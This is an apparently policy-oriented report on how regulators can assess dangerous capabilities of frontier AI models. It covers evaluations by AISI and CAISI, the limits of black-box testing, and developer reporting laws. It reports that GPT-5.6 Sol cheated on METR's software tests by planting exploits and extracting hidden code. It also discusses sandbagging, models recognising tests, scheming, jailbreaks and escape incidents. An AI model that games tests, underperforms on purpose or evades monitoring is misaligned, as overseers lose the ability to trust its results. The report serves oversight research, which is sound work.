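AISI's experts took ten minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known method. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. Because AISI identifies them only as Model A and Model B, a regulator in another country that wanted to know which developers had weak safeguards would have to repeat the work.

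Anonymous results are also hard to combine with other evidence. A regulator can't match an unnamed score with a compute record or an incident, so it can't compare the signals model by model to learn whether they miss the same models. AISI could partly solve this without naming anyone publicly, by publishing how many developers have a model above each level or by giving other regulators the names in confidence.

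### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese models

CAISI names the models in its published evaluations of Chinese open-weight AI. The earliest evaluation covered several DeepSeek models. NIST reported that the best American model beat them on almost every benchmark, most clearly in software engineering and hacking.

| Model | Published | Tests | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and earlier | September 2025 | Several fields | Behind the best US model almost everywhere |
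| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 benchmarks in 4 fields | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks in 5 fields | Similar to GPT-5, which was about 8 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 benchmarks in 4 fields | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall (6 months older) and Opus 4.6 at hacking (4 months older) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2 hacking tests | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the US leaders |

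The gap between two models depends heavily on the test. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI measured 40% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 73.5% for GPT-5. A regulator that had seen only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally dangerous.

To combine results across tests, CAISI uses a simpler version of the method behind Epoch AI's index. This version models the probability that a model solves a task as σ(capability − difficulty), without a separate slope for each benchmark. CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about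 93% of the time.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, twice Epoch AI's estimate from the same month for the best open-weight models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions CAISI's finding that the gap between the two countries is widening. It notes that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

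CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. But it still had to choose how to weight them. It gave each of its five fields equal weight, so hacking counted as much as mathematics, where DeepSeek nearly matched the leaders on three benchmarks. Weighting every benchmark equally would probably have narrowed the gap. A regulator worried about hacking should look at the hacking scores rather than the total.

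Its report on GLM-5.2 also gives named scores for American models, which could direct an audit. On CTF-Archive, another set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. Auditors interested in exploits who had time for only one model could therefore start with Mythos Preview.

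Two weeks later, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and went back to pooling results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives only an average for the leading American models. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average. Every leading model may have succeeded on about 20 tasks, or one may have succeeded on 35 and another on 5.

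Joint testing lets two institutes share tasks and check each other's work. It also leaves less room to suspect that one government has tilted the result. But the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking level rests on a single benchmark, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Scores also vary when a model is retested. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's report earlier that month, so a gap of two or three points between models is little evidence that one is more capable.

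### Secret tests

CAISI keeps some of its tests private so that developers can't train on the questions. It wrote PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI also uses part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. That part is semi-private, meaning that a few outsiders may have seen the tasks.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI (2026) compared the two models on public and private tests:

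| Benchmark | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 63% | 46% |

In software engineering, the gap is 5 points on the public test and 16 on the private one. DeepSeek could have caused this difference by training on material close to the public questions, but the gap is also 14 points on the hacking challenges, which are public. DeepSeek's model may instead be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. The comparison doesn't establish why the benchmarks DeepSeek picked were flattering, but it shows that a regulator shouldn't rely on benchmarks a developer picks.

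The US government has been adding private tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Unpublished chemistry questions, which Scale AI wrote with the center, followed in October. According to FedScoop, Scale's head of policy argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

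When test questions are secret, outside researchers can't check them for faults, which are common even in well-known public benchmarks. Secret questions also leak through use. When CAISI tests a closed model, it sends the questions to a cloud service that it does not control, whereas the questions for an open-weight model never leave CAISI's own servers. A regulator that tests dozens of closed models should therefore keep a reserve of unused questions and watch for models that do better on the used questions than on the unused ones.

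Even good secret tests cover only what their writers thought to check. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can differ from other models in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

### Several scores for one danger

A regulator would like a single number for how dangerous each model is. Work on chemical and biological misuse suggests that no such number exists. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, and gave each a profile with separate entries:

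- Knowledge is how well the model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects.
- Defence is how well the service's safeguards hold up when a user persists.
- Harm is how usable the dangerous content is when the model does comply, together with the share of harmful requests that yield no such content.

The design needs only black-box access, so a regulator could run it on any commercial model without the developer's cooperation.

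The correlations between knowledge, defence and severity of harm ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. Even the strongest leaves about 70% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in defence, and models that resisted well did not give less dangerous answers when their defences failed.

Each score would mislead a regulator if used alone. The knowledge score overstates the risk from a model that knows a lot but refuses reliably. The defence score understates the risk from a model that refuses nearly everything but gives seriously harmful answers when it does comply. The severity score leaves out how often the model complies. Suppose one model complies with 1% of harmful requests and those answers average 80 out of 100 for severity, while another complies with half and averages 40. The first scores twice as high on severity, but the second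 produces 25 times as much harm per request.

Twelve models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. By a standard approximation, the true value of the 0.557 correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.86, and models from the same family are not really independent. AISI's data point the same way, though. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Even two tests of the same model's safeguards can give different results. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to help develop an exploit.

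Jin and colleagues used an AI model to judge defence and harm. The model ranked answers in broadly the same order as three human experts did, but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. The team therefore uses its scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A regulator could use the scores to decide which model to examine next, but not whether any model is safe.

Defence, as FUSE uses the term, describes the whole service, including the company's filters as well as the model. These filters silently blocked up to 78.6% of exchanges, and a company can change them overnight.

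### Cost and continuity

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published what it costs to evaluate one model. Computing is probably a small part of the cost. At CAISI's listed prices, running DeepSeek V4 Pro on all 285 CTF-Archive challenges would cost about $1,000, even if it used its whole allowance on output. Ten runs of Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network would cost about $850. Frontier models with larger allowances cost more, but the larger expense is likely to be writing the tasks, paying experts to set baselines and checking results in a laboratory. Much of that work is done only once, so the cost per model falls as the regulator tests more of them, until models improve enough that it has to write new tests.

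A regulator that uses another country's results also needs that country to keep publishing them. The American center stopped publishing its assessments in about August 2026, and its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to Head Topics. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. The center still issues testing guidance, so regulators elsewhere can copy its methods, but they would have to run the tests themselves.

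## Why tests with limited access understate what a model can do

A model may score badly on a common test even if it has the skill being tested. AISI warns that its tests may underestimate the most that models can do, especially when an attacker uses them. It often cannot train the models further, does not give them as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build custom tools for them. Safeguards and sandbagging can also lower a score. All of these make tests less sensitive, so a regulator learns of a dangerous capability later or not at all. Before trusting a low score, the regulator needs to know which of these causes it can rule out with black-box access.

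### Refusals and filters

Testers can see when a model openly refuses, but to measure how much refusals lower its score, they need a version without safeguards. Anyone can make one from an open-weight model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models with and without safeguards in two families, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. It estimated each model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying how often the model answered dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless questions that stood in for them. In both families, safeguards lowered this estimate more for larger models.

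A model's effective capability is the share of questions it answers multiplied by the accuracy of its answers. Suppose safeguards cut the share of dangerous questions that a model answers from 95% to 10%. If its answers are 40% accurate, its effective capability falls from 38% to 4%. If they are 80% accurate, it falls from 76% to 8%, which is twice the drop from the same safeguards. This is part of why a tester who counts refusals as wrong answers underestimates the most knowledgeable models by the most. An accuracy estimate based on harmless questions may be too high if models are worse at dangerous ones.

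A tester can try to get around a closed model's safeguards. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. Black-box access is therefore often enough to get past refusals, but the work takes expert time. Testing 40 models would take 280 hours at seven hours each, roughly what AISI needed to jailbreak a well-defended model. It takes much less work for the developer to supply a version without safeguards.

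Silent filters are harder to notice, because a tester may take a blocked or empty answer as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can help the tester tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

### Weak prompts and tools

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. To measure its effect, AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and its tools for running commands. The model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

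The gain varies by field and over time. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the best tools built by outside developers raised success rates by almost 40% in late 2024, but the difference has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether newer models need less help or are running out of room to improve on that benchmark.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some agent tasks, better elicitation mattered much more than changing the model version. Where that still holds, a regulator that gives every model the same simple tools is partly ranking the models by how well those tools suit them.

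The best evidence that a test understated a model's abilities is a score that rises when someone puts more effort into eliciting them. Testers with only black-box access can improve their prompts and tools, but they can't train the model. Someone else could also always find a better method than theirs. Time limits their effort too, since spending two weeks on each of 40 models would take one team more than a year and a half.

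### Too little time or compute

A model that works on a task for hours uses millions of tokens, and many tests stop it before it has finished. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this limit. The team, mostly at AISI, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than tests commonly allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted each task at least five times. The table shows the average gain on each of five benchmarks outside hacking, across six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

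| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

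The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving between one and two more problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising, because the new limits were less than double the old ones. On HealthBench, however, models gained almost nothing from a limit 625 times as high.

Hacking scores kept rising. All ten models that took a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. On a simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues measure this improvement as

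growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

which gives the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model's score rises from 40% to 43% as the limit doubles from 25 million to 50 million tokens, the growth is about 10 points per tenfold increase. The team treats a curve as levelling off if growth is below one point. A tester can calculate this with black-box access by recording how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task. The main obstacles are the cost and any limits the developer places on how often customers can query the model.

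Newer models made better use of large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Tests with a low budget therefore understate the abilities of the newest models more than those of older ones, which makes progress look slower than it is.

A model also gains more from repeated attempts when the software reports whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback but only 9.3 without it. Hackers often learn at once whether an attack has worked, so a test with feedback is fairly realistic for hacking. It is less realistic for biology, where it may take weeks to find out that an experiment has failed.

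### How to score a model that cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of the software tasks it could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of software. On one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

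| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three are based on the same model and the same attempts. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which were already few. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

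METR usually counts cheating as failure, which probably understates what a model can do honestly, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting every cheat as a success probably overstates it. A regulator concerned about hacking should look at the cheating itself, since finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software takes some hacking skill.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. A regulator that had only automated pass/fail results might have counted the model's cheating as success.

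### Sandbagging

A model can sandbag because its developer trained it to hide a capability, or because a low score would serve its own goals. A developer can also cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppressing it.

AISI has confirmed that models, including open-weight ones several generations old, can subtly sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. Some have also done so without being told to, in scenarios that researchers designed to encourage it. But AISI wrote in December 2025 that researchers had not yet found unprompted sandbagging in actual evaluations. It had used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

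Finding no reasoning about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 2,700 transcripts would mean, with 95% confidence, that such reasoning occurs in fewer than about 0.11% of runs, if the monitor never missed it and the transcripts were independent. The search could not detect a model that sandbagged without writing about it. AISI also found that monitors become less accurate on harder tasks, where models make more unintentional mistakes.

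One idea for detecting sandbagging from answers alone comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. A person who knows nothing should get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Someone who scores much lower must know some of the answers to avoid them. On 100 questions, a guesser would score 15 or less only about 1% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The method would also miss any model that scored badly but not below chance.

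#### An audit game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder trial. One team at AISI prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Testers had 160 person-hours to find them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three that were not underperforming. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They found the one they had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

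Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the first team was trying to fool the testers. But the testers had much more time and access than a regulator would have for a routine screen. At 48 hours per model, checking 40 models would take 1,920 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

The most useful finding was that further training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, while training on answers from other tests did not. This training was still an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. That matters less to a regulator measuring capability, which wants to know the highest score a model can reach, regardless of why it scored lower before.

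This remedy requires permission to train the model and someone to supply a correct answer, which may not be possible for a task that no human expert can do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

Access to a model's internals may offer another way to uncover capabilities it hides. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that researchers had made to sandbag. Changing the internal activity at one layer of each model restored its full capability. Frontier models are far larger, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model that learned to sandbag by itself.

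### Models that recognise tests

A model that sandbags only during tests must be able to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which records came from tests.

The results are AUROC scores. A model's AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen case of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest in each company's family always scored highest.

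Any one company's real traffic probably differs from the public records in this study. Li and colleagues also gave the models an advantage by asking them directly, since a model working on a task may never consider the question. The study did not measure whether models behave differently once they recognise a test.

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming (secretly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The models may have behaved better partly because they knew they were being tested, a complication that Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) acknowledges.

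A rough calculation suggests that awareness does not explain the whole improvement. Suppose the awareness figures apply to o3, awareness is equally likely in every case, and an aware model never acts covertly. The rise in awareness would then lower covert actions from 13% to about 10.5%, far above the observed 0.4%. However, models may be most likely to notice a test in the cases designed to tempt them, and they may notice without writing it down, so awareness could explain much more.

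Reading a model's chain of thought reveals only the awareness of being tested that the model puts into words. Li and colleagues report that in one study, models that don't reason in writing mentioned this awareness less than 1% of the time. Researchers with access to a model's internals can weaken the activity associated with recognising a test, and several teams have found that this changes the model's behaviour.

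### How much access is enough

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The last column of the table matches the levels to the causes of low scores.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What it helps with |
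|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions without safeguards, chain of thought | System prompt, outline of training topics, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Refusals, limits on compute, weak prompts and tools |
| AL2 | Also further training and the probability of each output token | Also detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Also skills that need training to bring out, including some hidden by sandbagging |
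| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity and filters | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 working days | Also signs of sandbagging and test awareness inside the model |

AL1, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, includes much more than an ordinary customer gets. Someone with a paid account can improve weak prompts and extend short time limits, but has to break the safeguards to get past refusals.

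Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, but testers have often had less. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which leaves little time to design new tests or rerun ones that fail. Extra information is also of little use on such a schedule, because testers don't have time to read it.

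*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, make the same case. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they think of. Black-box methods have also been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Auditors who can train a model or examine its internals have more ways to find hidden behaviour, and those who can see the developer's own results can check the developer's claims.

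*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. This access produces concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any model design, and lets auditors choose new inputs and repeat them easily. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access.

The two positions are compatible if regulators use black-box tests for screening and deeper access for audits. A screen only has to put models in roughly the right order, but limited access can change that order because it lowers some models' scores more than others. Short time limits hold back newer models more, refusals hide more of what knowledgeable models can do, and sandbagging could affect a single model. A model that should score 60% might get 20%, while one that should score 50% might get 45%. If every model lost 10 points instead, the regulator could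 lower its threshold by 10 points and flag the same models.

Although a high black-box score is a good reason to audit a model, a low score is therefore only a weak reason not to. The regulator can make scores understate capabilities more evenly across models by requesting versions without safeguards and by extending the token limit for any model whose score is near the threshold and still rising. Neither step would rule out sandbagging, so the regulator should also audit a few low-scoring models, preferably ones that use a lot of training compute or do well on related tests.

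### Deeper access while the model stays with its developer

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A model without safeguards would be useful to criminals, and the probabilities of output tokens can reveal details of a model's design. Several arrangements could let outsiders learn more about a model without giving them a copy of its parameters, but developers have tried only some of them.

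Testers already use versions of models without safeguards. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards to attack. The tester has to trust that the version without safeguards is otherwise the same model. It can partly check this by running harmless tests with and without the safeguards, which should produce similar scores.

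Such access can come with restrictions on what testers publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Developers can offer remote training, in which testers submit training examples through an online interface while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. Companies have offered this before, along with token probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide AL2. Remote training would let testers use the single-answer method from the audit game on closed models.

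Testers could work on site, examining a model's internals on the developer's own machines. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried full access to a closed model's internals. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for sensitive documents, in which only some members of an audit team read them on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Inspectors in other industries routinely work this way. On-site testing takes up scarce experts' time, so it suits audits better than screening.

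A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program without revealing its contents to the computer's owner. The developer would load its model, the regulator would load its test questions, and neither would see the other's material. CAISI could then test closed models without exposing its secret questions. Charnock and colleagues consider enclaves promising but still too cumbersome for reliable use at scale, partly because all parties have to be online at the same time.

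A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its model, run a test, and prove that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers. The regulator could check the proof without seeing the model's parameters. This remains a proposal for frontier models because the methods need to become much more efficient to handle such large computations.

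A proof of this kind would stop a developer from inventing results or secretly testing a different model. But it would not make the test better at bringing out what the model can do. If the model sandbagged, the score would be misleadingly low and the proof would still be valid.

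## What developers must report

Developers can run their own models without safeguards, train them further and examine their internals, so they can avoid most of the problems that lower outside testers' scores. They can also test a model long before anyone else has access to it. Requiring them to report what they find takes few of a regulator's resources, but the regulator then depends on developers to look for dangerous capabilities and describe the results honestly.

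Three American states and the EU have passed laws that require developers to report some information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, borrow much of SB 53's wording and take effect in January 2027.

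In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. The Code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but developers that don't follow it must show another way that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki.

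Reports under these laws describe either incidents that have already happened or capabilities that a developer has found by testing. A regulator looking for early warnings needs the capability reports most, but the laws are more precise about incidents.

### Reports about incidents

All three states define a critical safety incident as any of the same four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
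- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

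| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
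| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, as in New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office and national authorities | No regular summary required |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

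California's deadline is longer than New York's, and it may also start later, because SB 53 does not define when a developer has discovered an incident. Suppose a developer finds records on 1 March that strongly suggest an incident, and its investigators confirm it on 21 March. A report would be due in New York by 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 21 March and has until 5 April.

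The Code requires much more detail than the states do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that signatories must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role in it and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A root-cause analysis is more useful for screening because it can show which capability the model used, so the regulator can check other models for it.

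Many serious events fall outside the state definition. A developer whose model's parameters are stolen doesn't have to report the theft if nobody is hurt. Incidents involving models below the compute threshold don't count either, however serious. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. That description leaves out the provision on deception, which is the only one of the four that doesn't require harm.

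In September 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. One proposal was to add loss-of-control incidents like the hack of another company that July, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The recommendations, released in November, include wider incident reporting but are not yet law.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would go further. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a non-lawyer, reads the bill as requiring developers to report within 72 hours whenever they lose control of a model, even if no harm results. The post also argues that no networked test environment is perfectly secure, so a regulator might receive many reports of minor escapes. The regulator would need staff to sort them, but it would learn what models can do before anyone was hurt.

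### Dangerous capabilities found in testing

US federal law does not generally require a developer to disclose a dangerous capability that has caused no harm, according to a September 2026 explainer by the broadcaster CNA. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they decide it is material to investors, but a worrying test result does not count as an incident.

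The states partly fill this gap, mainly for developers that also meet the revenue test.

| Law | When a model is released | When a developer uses a model internally |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
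| Illinois, SB 315 | Same, in machine-readable form | Same as New York |
| EU Code | Report on the model and its risks to the AI Office | No separate regular summary |

Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model, without safeguards, could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but nobody has been harmed. The developer's disclosure duties depend on its size and on what it does with the model.

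If a large developer releases the model, all three states require it to publish a summary of its risk assessment, which should include the result. A developer that has signed the Code must also describe its risk assessment to the AI Office. If a smaller developer releases the same model, the states require it to publish only basic facts that would not reveal the danger, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions.

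If a large developer instead keeps the model for its own staff, it must send the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". The developer could argue that this finding doesn't belong in the summary, because the danger comes from novices with bad intentions and only its trusted employees have access. A finding that the model could evade the developer's own controls would fit the wording much better. If the developer shelves the model, none of the state laws appears to require a report.

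Even when a capability belongs in the internal-use summary, the states may learn of it late. If developers find dangerous capabilities at random times and report every three months, the average wait is a month and a half and the longest is three months. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, counted from the closed model's release, so a regulator would still usually have some warning before open-weight models catch up. But California lets the developer set a longer reporting schedule without the state's agreement.

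SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in such a contract might therefore prevent California from learning about a model built for the federal government.

### System cards as evidence

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and risks. Large companies were already publishing these cards, and all three states accept one as a transparency report if it contains the required summaries.

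If a company reports in a system card that its model has a dangerous capability, a regulator should usually believe it. The company had the best access to the model, and admitting the danger invites scrutiny and may oblige the company to pay for stronger safeguards. The report isn't conclusive, since a company may also want customers and investors to think its model is powerful.

A card that reports no danger is weaker evidence than one that reports danger. The laws require assessment summaries but don't specify which tests a developer must run, how much effort to put into elicitation, or how to present the results. The developer can also remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An auditor could later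 compare the two versions, but a regulator screening many models would probably see only the redacted one.

### Why companies' categories don't match

Developers often summarise their findings by placing a model in a category they have defined themselves. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Anthropic's "CB-1" category covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and "CB-2" covers help with novel ones.

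A regulator can't treat OpenAI's "High" as equivalent to Anthropic's "CB-1". OpenAI uses its two levels for hacking as well as biology, whereas Anthropic's two categories apply only to chemical and biological weapons. Even within biology, each company chooses its own tests and decides how much help to a user counts as significant. Two identical models could also receive different labels if one company applies a category whenever it can't rule a capability out and the other waits for positive evidence.

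The documents that define these categories are also vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks, which describe how each company intends to identify and manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded their reasoning and supporting quotations for every score.

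Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, for every criterion, it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12.
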